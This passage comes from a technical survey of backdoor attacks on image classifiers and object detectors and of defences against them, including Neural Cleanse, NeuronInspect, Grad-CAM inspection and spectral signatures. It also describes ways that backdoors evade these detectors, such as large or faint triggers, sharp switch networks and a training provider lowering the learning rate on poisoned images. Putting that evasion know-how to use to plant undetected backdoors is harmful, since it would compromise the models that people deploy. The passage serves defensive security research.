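| 0.1 | 1% | 75% | 100% | 81.5 and 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 75% | 100% | 81.2 and 5.9 |

Reducing the trigger's area by a factor of 100 lowered the misclassification attack's success rate by only 15 percentage points. The disappearance rate did not change, but Raj and Arora warn against relying on it. It counts a bus as missing if the detector's confidence is below 50%, so a detector that is unsure about every bus has a disappearance rate of 100%. A weaker attack that trained only the text inputs also reached 100% at relative size 0.05. Average precision, which depends on how the detections rank against each other, was 82.7 without the trigger and 82.3 with it, so the trigger had almost no effect in that attack.

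Training and testing at different relative trigger sizes weakened both attacks. A detector trained at 0.2 and tested at 0.1 misclassified 66% of the objects, compared with 75% for one trained and tested at 0.1. In the disappearance attack, the average precision on triggered buses was 10.9 with mismatched sizes and 4.2 with matched sizes, so the detector with mismatched sizes found more of the buses.

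These results do not give the distance at which the trigger stops working. At a relative size of 0.05, the trigger is 20 pixels wide on a bus 400 pixels wide, but 2 pixels wide on a bus 40 pixels wide. Raj and Arora report a single rate for objects of all sizes, which could hide failures on distant objects.

### What gradient maps show on a detector

Several of these studies inspected detectors with Grad-CAM, which makes saliency maps. It takes the gradient of one output with respect to the values in a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It then weights each feature map in that layer by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that support the chosen output.

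Choosing which output to explain is harder for a detector than for a classifier. If the detector misclassifies an object, the score of the wrong class is an obvious choice, but if it fails to detect the object, there is no box and therefore no obvious score.

*Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) used the background class in this case. The triggers were almost invisible patterns over the whole image, but the heat maps still looked abnormal, with high values covering the entire image for disappearance and all the objects for misclassification. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also found that nearly invisible triggers moved the highlighted area to the wrong parts of the image. A defender could tell from such maps that something is wrong, but not what the trigger's pattern is.

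Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, used a spatial relation between two ordinary objects as the trigger, rather than a pattern. Their main example is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker changes only the labels of photographs that already show this relation, which made up 1.5% of the COCO training images. The relation depends on the relative positions of the two bounding boxes' edges, so it still holds if both boxes shrink by the same factor. The attacker therefore does not need to match sizes for the trigger to work.

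In a video with distances from 1 to 17 metres, YOLO-v3 misclassified the person as a stop sign in 98.7% of the frames, and YOLO-v8 in 99.5%. The disappearance rates were 98.3% and 96.4%, respectively. The attack was less reliable when the umbrella was only just in or out of position. In one video, YOLO-v8 detected a stop sign in 11% of the frames in which the relation did not hold.

Grad-CAM did not reveal this trigger on YOLO-v8. When the attack caused misclassification, the heat map was spread over the person and the umbrella, with no unusual hot spot. When it caused disappearance, no relevant region stood out. A defence that removes the highlighted region would therefore remove one of the real objects or have nothing to remove.

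The evidence consists of example images, so it does not show how often an inspector would miss the backdoor. The result for disappearance may also depend on the choice of output. YOLO-v8 has no background class and treats a region as background when all its class scores are low, so Shin's approach cannot be applied directly.

The layer that a defender inspects also matters. Zhao and colleagues plotted the class probabilities in two of YOLO-v3's grids. In the 40 by 40 grid, the probability of "stop sign" was high only at the person under the umbrella. The 80 by 80 grid showed no such effect, probably because each of its cells takes in too little of the image to include both objects.

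Changes in size and position also make it harder to find a trigger by averaging input gradients over many images. If a 50-by-50-pixel trigger appears at random places in 640-by-640-pixel images, it covers any one pixel in only about 0.6% of them, so the average gradient there is weak. A defender could first crop each object and scale it to a common size, which would line up triggers that keep the same size and position relative to the object. Cropping to the person's box would not help with the umbrella, because most of it lies outside the box.

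## Neural Cleanse and the trigger size at which it fails

A defender needs triggered images to average their gradients. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is designed for users who have only a finished model and clean images. It searches for a possible trigger for each class and checks whether one class needs an unusually small pattern. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new defences.

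If the attacker's trigger sends every image to the target class, the smallest pattern with that effect can't be larger than the trigger. Nobody has trained the model to respond to a small pattern for a clean class, so the defender should need a larger one. The size of that larger pattern depends on the model and its classes, and it determines which trigger sizes Neural Cleanse can detect.

### Searching for a mask and a pattern

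The search uses the insertion formula x′ = (1 − m)x + mp, but the mask m and the pattern p are now the unknowns. For each class, it minimises

average loss on the stamped images, with that class as the label + λ × sum of the mask values

The defender makes the stamped images by applying the current mask and pattern to clean images. The first term falls as the model assigns more of them to the chosen class. The second term penalises the sum of the mask's values (its L1 norm), and λ sets how strong this penalty is. The model's weights stay fixed.

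1. Choose a class and start with an arbitrary mask and pattern.
2. Stamp them on a batch of clean images and compute the total above.
3. Change every mask and pattern value slightly in the direction that reduces the total.
4. Adjust λ so that more than 99% of the stamped images still go to the chosen class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mask settles, record its sum, and move on to the next class.

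Step 3 relies on input gradients. If g is the input gradient at one pixel of a stamped grey image, the derivatives of the total at that pixel are:

- for the mask value: (p − x) × g + λ
- for the pattern value: m × g

The search averages the gradients over the batch, so the mask grows at a pixel only if the pattern at that pixel reduces the loss by more than λ per unit of mask.

For example, in the earlier model with two pixels and three classes, a clean ship has pixel 1 at 1 and pixel 2, where the trigger goes, at 0. With the label "frog", the input gradient is 1.75 at pixel 1 and −4.41 at pixel 2. Suppose the pattern is 0 at pixel 1 and 1 at pixel 2. Extending the mask over pixel 1 hides the ship and lowers the loss at a rate of 1.75, while extending it over pixel 2 adds the trigger and lowers the loss at a rate of 4.41. If λ is 3, the total rises by 1.25 per unit of mask at pixel 1 and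 falls by 1.41 at pixel 2, so the mask grows only over the trigger. If λ is 1, the mask grows over both pixels.

No fixed λ would suit the whole search. Once the model assigns the chosen class a high probability, the classification loss and its gradient are close to zero, and the penalty starts to shrink the mask toward zero. The adjustment in step 4 prevents this.

### The anomaly index

The search always produces some pattern, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether any of the masks is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues compute for each class

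anomaly index = distance of its mask sum from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the classes' absolute distances from the median mask sum. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sums follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask sum is below the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has seven classes with mask sums of 12, 68, 74, 80, 86, 90 and 98. The median is 80. The distances from it, in increasing order, are 0, 6, 6, 10, 12, 18 and 68, so the MAD is 10. The first class is 68 below the median, so its index is 68 / 14.8 = 4.6, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The table compares this case with two others.

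| Case | Backdoored class | Clean classes | Median | MAD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 12 | 68 to 98 | 80 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Larger trigger | 55 | 68 to 98 | 80 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Larger trigger, clean masks doubled | 55 | 136 to 196 | 160 | 20 | 3.5 |

In the second case, the backdoored class still has the smallest mask, but Neural Cleanse misses it because any mask above about 50 counts as normal. In the third, the same mask of 55 stands out because the clean classes need larger ones. The trigger size at which the method fails therefore depends on the size of the clean classes' masks.

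Detection also depends on how much the clean masks vary in size, because the cut-off is the median minus 2.97 times the MAD. If the MAD exceeds about a third of the median, the cut-off is below zero, and Neural Cleanse can't flag any class, even one with a single-pixel trigger.

The index also fails when a model has only two classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index of such a model is always 0.67. Both masks are equally far from the median, so this distance is also the MAD, and the index is 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass every two-class model, such as one that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased.

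False alarms are a risk when a model has many classes. Wang and colleagues state that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, but this applies to a single value. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 29 of the 1,282 clean classes in their largest face recognition model trained on poisoned data. They flagged 23 clean classes in that model. They consider such errors tolerable because the flagged classes are easier to attack than the others and repairing them reduces accuracy only slightly.

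### What the search finds for small triggers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four with the BadNets attack, using an opaque white square that covered 1% to 2% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognition models from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons in a trained network and then retrains the network. One of these models had a square trigger and the other had a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covering 7% of the image. All six models had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

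| Model | Classes | Mask sum of the attacker's trigger | Mask sum of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

The index uses only the last column. For the first three models, the two mask sums are close, so the size of the attacker's trigger largely determines whether Neural Cleanse detects it. The Trojan Square model responds to a pattern that is less than a tenth the size of the attacker's square and lies in another part of the image. An attacker can therefore use a large trigger and still leave a small one for the defender to find. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Trojan Attack's side effects on other neurons, which let a wider range of patterns activate the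 backdoor.

### How large a trigger can be

To find the trigger size at which Neural Cleanse fails, Wang and colleagues trained GTSRB models with white squares from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%). The reconstructed mask grew with the square. For squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels (19% of the image), the mask's sum was within the range of the clean classes' sums, and the anomaly index, averaged over ten rounds, fell below 2.

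Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on MNIST. The paper attributes the difference to the number of classes. A single pattern has to make the model assign images from all the other classes to one class, and the paper expects this to require a larger mask when there are more classes. The limits for MNIST, GTSRB and YouTube Face rise in the order this explanation predicts, but three datasets are weak evidence, especially as the limit for GTSRB, with 43 classes, is only about one percentage point higher than for MNIST, with 10. Faces, digits and traffic signs also differ in other ways that could affect the masks.

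All the triggers in this test were opaque. Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large triggers more easily, and leave large but less obvious triggers to future work. Chen and colleagues had already published triggers of this kind in 2017, using overlays.

An overlay at 20% opacity has a slightly larger mask sum than a 14 by 14 square, so it would be near or beyond the GTSRB limit if the search reconstructed it exactly. For a linear classifier that spreads its weight evenly, the search could reduce the sum by choosing a pattern with more contrast than the attacker's, but not by concentrating the mask on fewer pixels.

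*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar problem with triggers made from natural reflections. These triggers change an image's appearance only slightly but have a large mask sum, so the backdoor can escape detection even if the search reconstructs the trigger correctly.

The most recent test also suggests that the search itself can fail. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They examined 50 versions of CLIP that they had tuned for particular classification tasks, 40 of which had a backdoor. Most of the triggers were faint or warped the whole image. One changed each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

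Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 4 of the 40 backdoored models and flagged 140 clean classes across all 50 models. Its AUROC was 0.495. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Jindal and colleagues argue that the penalty on the mask sum pushes a few pixels to extreme values, and that the search never finds a faint pattern over the whole image. Their method instead limits the change at each pixel, and it classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. However, their experiment does not isolate the effect of trigger size, because they ran the search on photographs that belonged to none of the model's classes. They also tuned CLIP by training a small additional network, and the resulting models are unlike the classifiers for which Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse.

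### Failures with small triggers

Neural Cleanse can also miss small triggers. Qiu and colleagues trained four large networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the image as the trigger. The attack success rate was above 99% in every case. They ran the original Neural Cleanse code on one clean and one backdoored model for each combination.

| Network | Layers | Flagged on CIFAR-10 | Flagged on GTSRB |
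|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | Only the backdoored model | Both models |
| ResNet101 | 101 | Neither | Both models |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | Neither | Neither |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | Neither | Neither |

Neural Cleanse gave the correct answer for both models in only one of the eight combinations. Qiu and colleagues conclude that it almost always fails on deeper networks. The number of weights doesn't explain this, since VGG19 has about as many as the others. But the networks differ in design as well as depth, and one pair of models per combination is too few to show how much the index varies between training runs. Qiu and colleagues still consider Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three defences they tested.

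In the deeper networks, the reconstructed patterns had features of the target class instead of the trigger. *Pick your Poison* gives an example from CIFAR-10, where the search for the class "airplane" produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane. Such a pattern can make a network assign almost every image to that class, even without a backdoor. If the clean classes have compact patterns of this kind, their masks are also small, and the backdoored class no longer stands out.

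In *TABOR*, which proposes a rival defence, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) also report that Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors. It also raised a false alarm on a clean model. They tested 40 backdoored models, with squares and browser logos in different corners of the image as triggers. The triggers measured 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels on GTSRB, all within the limit that Wang and colleagues had found, and 20 by 20 to 100 by 100 pixels on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

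On the larger photographs, the reconstructed mask never covered more than 14% of the trigger's area, and in three of the 20 models it did not overlap the trigger at all. The penalty favours compact masks, so low coverage alone is not an error, but a mask with no overlap suggests that the search has found an unrelated pattern. Guo, Wang and colleagues argue that varying the trigger's size, shape and position changes how many such patterns the search encounters.

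Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who detected squares, triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB. Both groups used networks with six convolutional layers for this dataset, so depth does not explain the difference. Developers of a rival defence have less reason to find the best settings for Neural Cleanse, but Qiu and colleagues, who had no competing method to promote, also found both kinds of error.

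### Unlearning the reconstructed trigger

Once the defender has a reconstructed trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of 10% of the training data, or the full set for PubFig, which has only 5,850 training images. They stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the sample for one epoch (a single pass). This training reverses the original poisoning, because the model now incurs a high loss whenever the trigger changes its prediction.

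The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original trigger before and after this neutralisation, along with two comparisons.

| Model | Before | Unlearning with the reconstruction | Unlearning with the original trigger | Training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.1% |
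| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. It rose by 7 to 8 points in the Trojan models, whose accuracy the attack had reduced.

The last column shows that the reconstructed trigger was needed to remove the backdoor from the first four models, since further training on clean images alone left it almost intact. For the Trojan models, training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor, so the good results for those models are weak evidence that the reconstructed trigger resembled the real one.

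Pruning, which switches off neurons instead of retraining them, depends much more on that resemblance. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly they responded to images with the reconstructed trigger than to clean ones. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked neurons to zero. On GTSRB, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points.

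On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of neurons reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. The two triggers relied on largely different neurons. Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons that mattered most for each trigger and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. The result was 0.10 for Trojan Square, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the four BadNets models. A defender doesn't have the original trigger, so they could measure only the 10.1% and would wrongly believe that pruning had worked.

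Unlearning can help even when the index fails. When Wang and colleagues put a separate backdoor into every GTSRB class, there were no clean classes for comparison. The search still reconstructed the triggers, and unlearning all of them reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%. The same approach might work for a single trigger that is too large for the index, but Wang and colleagues give no success rates for that case.

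Neural Cleanse must search repeatedly when several triggers target the same class. In a test on GTSRB images with nine white squares in different places as triggers, one round of searching and unlearning found and removed only one trigger. Three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Jindal and colleagues applied unlearning to triggers that cover the whole image, using patterns from their own search. The attacks' average success rate fell from 84% to 6%, while accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 93% to 5% for the warping attack, which no fixed pattern can reproduce exactly. Their main results do not include training on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reconstructed patterns.

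### Other assumptions and the cost of the search

Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are clean. On GTSRB, the index became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because the backdoored classes then influenced the median and the MAD. The limit was 3 of 10 classes on MNIST and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

They also assume that the trigger works on images from every class. Chan and Ong's attacks poison only one base class, and a search for a pattern that works on all classes may miss such a backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for every pair of base and target class, and this worked for one pair on MNIST. Ten classes give 90 pairs, but the 1,283 classes of YouTube Face give more than 1.6 million. At the 14.6 seconds per class that they needed on that dataset, checking every pair would take about nine months on one graphics processor. They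 propose a divide-and-conquer method to shorten this search, but did not evaluate it in detail.

The standard search on YouTube Face took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early and completing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random. This shortcut can miss the target class if its mask shrinks late. Reese and colleagues show a model from their programme in which the target class's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation and only later became the smallest.

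Wang and colleagues name two broader limitations in their conclusion. They tested the method only on images, and a defender would need a new way to describe the trigger and measure its size for other kinds of data. They also examined only five countermeasures an attacker might use, including larger triggers.

Reese and colleagues reached a similar judgement after several years of tests. Methods that reconstruct triggers performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but they assume a consistent trigger that causes only a small change in the features the network computes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, were also too slow, taking an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector when the programme allowed ten minutes. NeuronInspect does not search for a trigger, and its developers also reran Neural Cleanse for comparison.

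## NeuronInspect and the gradient maps of clean images

Neural Cleanse is slow because it optimises a separate mask and pattern for every class. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) avoids this search. The defender again has the model's weights and a few clean images. For each class, the defender computes a map of the pixels that would raise that class's score. Huang and colleagues expected the target class's map to highlight the place where the trigger goes, even though none of the images contains it.

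Trigger size should matter less to such a method, because the defender never has to reconstruct the trigger or decide whether it is unusually small. Huang and colleagues also argue that a large patch covers part of the object, which can change the prediction by itself and spoil the reconstruction. A gradient map of a clean image avoids that problem because no patch covers the object.

### From a clean image to a map

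The maps are a variant of an older kind of saliency map. Close to a given image x, the output for class y is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

f_y(x) ≈ w_y · x + b_y, where w_y = ∂f_y/∂x

Here w_y is the input gradient of the output for class y.

Huang and colleagues made two changes to this calculation. First, they used each class's score before softmax converts the scores to probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when the other scores fall. In the earlier model with two pixels and three classes, the score for "frog" depends only on pixel 2, where the trigger goes. On a clean image of a ship, the score's gradient is 0 at pixel 1 and 5 at pixel 2. The gradient of the probability of "frog" is −0.21 at pixel 1 and 0.52 at pixel 2, so it also reflects the ship's features.

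Second, they set negative values to zero while passing the gradient back through the network, so the map shows only positive contributions and is no longer the true gradient. For example, if a pixel raises the score by 3 through one unit and lowers it by 3 through another, its true gradient is 0, but its value in the map is 3.

### Three features and an outlier test

Each map M then receives scores for three features, and Huang and colleagues expected the target class to have the lowest scores. The first, sparseness, is the L1 norm of the map:

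f_sparse(M) = Σ |Mᵢⱼ|

The name is confusing because a low score means few or weak highlights. Huang and colleagues therefore call the target class's map the "least sparse" in their paper, but describe it as sparse on their poster.

The second feature, smoothness, applies a Laplacian filter L, which compares each pixel with its neighbours:

f_smooth(M) = Σ |(M ∗ L)ᵢⱼ|

An evenly highlighted block scores low because only its edges differ from their surroundings. The same number of scattered pixels would score much higher.

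The third, persistence, compares the maps of one class across k clean images:

f_persistent(M₁, …, M_k) = ‖T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(M_k)‖₁

The function T thresholds each map into ones and zeros, and ⊕ is the exclusive or (XOR). With two maps, the score is the number of pixels highlighted in only one of them. It should be low for the target class because the trigger goes in the same place in every image.

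The defender adds up the three scores with weights λ:

f_combined = λ_sp f_sparse + λ_sm f_smooth + λ_pe f_persistent

The outlier test resembles the one in Neural Cleanse but uses the combined scores instead of the mask sums. Both tests flag classes that lie below the median and have an index above 2.

### Opaque triggers from one pixel to a fifth of the image

Huang and colleagues tested the method on small convolutional networks with an injection ratio of 1%, presumably of the whole training set. On MNIST, they used triggers from a single pixel to 4 by 4 pixels (2% of the image). The index was 1.77 for the clean model, 3.64 for the one-pixel trigger, 6.67 for 2 by 2, 6.22 for 3 by 3 and 6.05 for 4 by 4. The method flagged the right class for every trigger size.

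NeuronInspect tested 20 backdoored models on GTSRB, one for each combination of two trigger patterns, two image corners and five trigger sizes. It also ran Neural Cleanse on these models. For each size, the table gives the range of results over the four combinations of pattern and corner. Trigger areas are for a 32 by 32 image.

| Trigger | Area | NeuronInspect index | Neural Cleanse index | Neural Cleanse flagged only the target class |
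|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one model) | – | 1.34 | 1.42 | – |
| 6 by 6 | 3.5% | 3.04–3.21 | 2.43–2.82 | 3 of 4 |
| 8 by 8 | 6.3% | 3.75–4.03 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 by 10 | 9.8% | 3.79–4.02 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 by 12 | 14.1% | 3.67–3.80 | 1.77–2.44 | 0 of 4 |
| 14 by 14 | 19.1% | 3.54–3.66 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 |

NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20 models. Neural Cleanse had already become unreliable with triggers of 12 by 12 pixels. Its index was still above 2 in three of the four settings, but in one of these it flagged a clean class along with the target class, and in the other two it flagged only clean classes. At 14 by 14, it flagged nothing. Wang and colleagues had found a limit of about this size on the same dataset, which suggests that Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse fairly.

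Another experiment used up to four triggers for the same target class, one in each corner. Both methods detected the backdoor, but Neural Cleanse's index fell steeply as the number of triggers grew, while NeuronInspect's stayed relatively high.

NeuronInspect took 54 seconds to check the 43 classes of GTSRB, while Neural Cleanse took 557 seconds on the same graphics processor. However, NeuronInspect identifies only the target class and does not produce a trigger pattern that the defender could use for unlearning. To get one, the defender could run Neural Cleanse on the flagged class alone, which would add about 13 seconds at the measured speed.

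### Why opacity may matter more than area

The earlier calculation for a linear classifier helps explain why the index changed so little between 8 by 8 and 14 by 14 pixels. For a trigger of opacity m to raise the target class's score by 1, the weights on its pixels must add up to 1/m. If all the weights are positive, this sum is also the amount the trigger adds to the map's L1 norm. An opaque trigger therefore adds 1 to the sparseness score whatever its area, while a trigger at 10% opacity adds 10.

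A larger area even improves the smoothness score. For an opaque square with sides of *a* pixels and equal weights, the score is 8/*a* if the square does not touch the edge of the image. This gives 8 for a single pixel, 4 for 2 by 2 pixels and 0.57 for 14 by 14. On MNIST, the single pixel had a much lower index than the other triggers, but the index did not rise further beyond 2 by 2.

Persistence can depend on area because XOR over more than two maps counts a pixel if it is highlighted in an odd number of them. A trigger region highlighted in every map adds nothing to the score if the number of images is even, but adds its whole area if the number is odd, which is 196 pixels for a 14 by 14 patch and 1,024 for an overlay. With an odd number, the target class of an overlay attack would have the worst possible score because its map is the same for every image. A defender who applies the formula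 as written should therefore use an even number of images.

Huang and colleagues tested one overlay on GTSRB, a translucent trigger covering the whole image. They report its transparency as 10%, which most likely means an opacity of 10%. NeuronInspect flagged the target class with an index of 2.24, while Neural Cleanse had an index of 1.44 and flagged nothing.

On a 32 by 32 image, this overlay has a mask sum of about 102, close to the 100 of an opaque 10 by 10 patch. Neural Cleanse detected the 10 by 10 patch in all four settings, so the trigger's total size does not explain why the method missed the overlay. The search may have failed to find a faint pattern spread over so many pixels, as Jindal and colleagues later argued for their own overlay triggers. The clean classes in this model may also have had smaller masks than usual.

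NeuronInspect's own index was much lower for the overlay than for any of the patches, as expected from the L1 norm calculation. The experiment included only one overlay at one opacity, so it cannot show where detection stops. Testing a 5% overlay, or a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at several opacities, would have been useful.

### Weak points in the evidence

An index of 2.24 is convincing only if clean models rarely reach the threshold of 2. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one clean class in 43 would pass this threshold by chance, as with Neural Cleanse, even with the correction factor of 1.4826. The clean GTSRB model stayed well below the threshold, but Huang and colleagues report only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably.

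It is also unclear whether NeuronInspect uses that factor. The paper defines the index as a class's distance from the median divided by the median absolute deviation, but then refers to a "normalized" index. If it omits the factor, its figures are not comparable with those of Neural Cleanse. The overlay's 2.24 would become 1.51 on the corrected scale, below the threshold of 2. All the opaque triggers would remain above the threshold, although the lowest GTSRB result would fall to 2.05.

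The ablation, in which Huang and colleagues tested the features separately on a backdoored GTSRB model, shows how much depends on combining them.

| Features used | Index | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.03 | Target class |
| Sparseness only | 1.73 | None |
| Smoothness only | 1.36 | None |
| Persistence only | 2.9 | Target class and two clean classes |

Replacing XOR with the mean squared difference between maps gave an index of 2.48 and one false alarm. With structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, the method flagged nothing.

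Combining the three features can work better than using any one of them alone. A clean class with an unusually low persistence score may have an ordinary L1 norm, which moves its combined score closer to the median. A target class that is fairly low on all three features stays far below the median. The result also depends on the weights for sparseness, smoothness and persistence, which are 0.1, 1 and 1 on MNIST, and 1, 1 and 10 on GTSRB. Multiplying all three weights by the same number does not change the index, so the only difference is that smoothness has ten times as much weight on MNIST, relative to the other two features.

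Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values. If they tuned them on models whose target class they knew, the results are too optimistic for a defender, who has a single suspicious model and does not know whether it contains a backdoor. The defender could set the weights by training backdoored models, but that requires training data and computing time, which the method is supposed to save.

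### Later tests

Two other groups ran NeuronInspect soon afterwards and got opposite results. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, used it on GTSRB with the original weights and a network of six convolutional layers. The index was above 2 for both BadNets and the Trojan Attack. This confirms the main finding, but only on the same dataset and with another small network.

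Pang and colleagues included NeuronInspect in TrojanZoo and tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an 18-layer network. They trained ten models for each of eight attacks, using triggers of 3 by 3 pixels. NeuronInspect's average index ranged from 0.41 to 1.28, below the threshold for every attack. It was highest for BadNets, the attack that NeuronInspect had detected in both earlier studies. Neural Cleanse had an average index above 2 for six of the eight attacks, including 3.08 for BadNets, so most of these backdoors were not unusually hard to detect.

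The weights may be part of the reason. Pang and colleagues set persistence to 1 and the other two features to 0.00001. Unless the values in their maps were very large, persistence alone decided the result. In the original ablation, however, persistence alone still found the target class, so the weights cannot be the whole explanation. Pang and colleagues also set the threshold in T to zero, which makes a pixel with a tiny positive gradient count as much as one at the centre of the trigger. The deeper network and the more varied photographs could matter too. Changing one of these conditions at a time would show whether the method fails on such networks or only needs different settings.

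NeuronInspect did keep its advantage in speed. It took 46 seconds per model in TrojanZoo, compared with about 1,800 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, considered a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model. They list NeuronInspect among the defences that the customer could use, but argue that a provider who controls the training can evade it. Their main experiment tests this only for Neural Cleanse. When the provider lowered the learning rate on poisoned images to a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models. A lower rate also weakens the backdoor, which makes the attack less reliable. The same method might work against NeuronInspect, since a weaker backdoor should leave a fainter trace in the target class's map, but the experiment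 did not test this.

### When clean images contain no trace of the trigger

Tang and colleagues also built an attack that NeuronInspect missed, and their analysis identifies a more basic weakness. They describe a backdoored model's output for the target class as

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x))

Here f is the normal classifier, g is the backdoor's output, and h is a switch that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. By the product rule, the backdoor's part of the gradient is

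∂(gh)/∂x = h × ∂g/∂x + g × ∂h/∂x

On a clean image, h is 0 and the first term disappears. The second term remains only if a slight change to the pixels would change the switch's value. Suppose the switch depends on a unit that returns max(0, pixel − 0.5). If the trigger pixel is 0 in a clean image, raising it to 0.1 leaves the unit at 0, so the gradient there is 0. The gradient is nonzero only when the pixel exceeds 0.5.

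To make the switch behave this way, Tang and colleagues attached a tiny separate network to an existing classifier. It reads a region of 4 by 4 pixels and recognises 4,368 black-and-white patterns. They also trained it to return zero for other patterns and random pieces of photographs. On GTSRB, both NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse gave the resulting model an index close to that of a clean one. A defender who knows what the model's structure should be can easily notice the added network, so this attack is less of a threat than it appears from the index.

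The argument also applies to ordinary poisoning, because a classifier can learn a sharp switch from its training images. For instance, Nguyen and Tran's attack trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images, which may have a similar effect. The switch is probably less sharp in BadNets models, because they aren't trained to ignore patterns that closely resemble the trigger.

Pang and colleagues compared one backdoored model's saliency maps for photographs with and without the trigger. Adding the trigger changed the target class's map by 8.52% on average, compared with 0.12% in a clean model, so much of the backdoor's effect on the map appeared only when the trigger was present.

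NeuronInspect works only if the trigger leaves a trace in the gradients of clean images. A defender who has the training set can instead compare clean and poisoned images, which are easier to separate when the clean images' gradients show no such trace.

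## Extracting a trigger signal from the input gradients of training images

Chan and Ong's defence compares the input gradients of clean and poisoned training images without knowing which are poisoned or how large the trigger is. It first estimates the poison signal, the part of the input gradient that the poisoned images have in common. To do this, it uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. The defence later uses the poison signal to flag poisoned images and retrain the model.

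Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, had already used SVD to find poisoned images. They applied it to learned representations, the values that the network computes for each image in a late layer, because the raw pixels did not separate poisoned images from clean ones. A network tends to amplify the trigger in these representations, since the trigger alone is strong evidence for the target class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process program code. Input gradients also depend on what the network has amplified, but they have one number for each pixel value, so a defender can view the extracted direction as a picture and add it to other images.

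### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Chan and Ong start from a hypothesis about what a network learns from poisoned images. It has two parts:

- Some neurons are active only when the image contains the trigger.
- These trigger neurons have much larger weights than other neurons.

The second part follows because a ship with the trigger still looks like a ship, so the neurons that respond to ships are active too. The trigger neurons have to outweigh the ship neurons to change the prediction to "frog".

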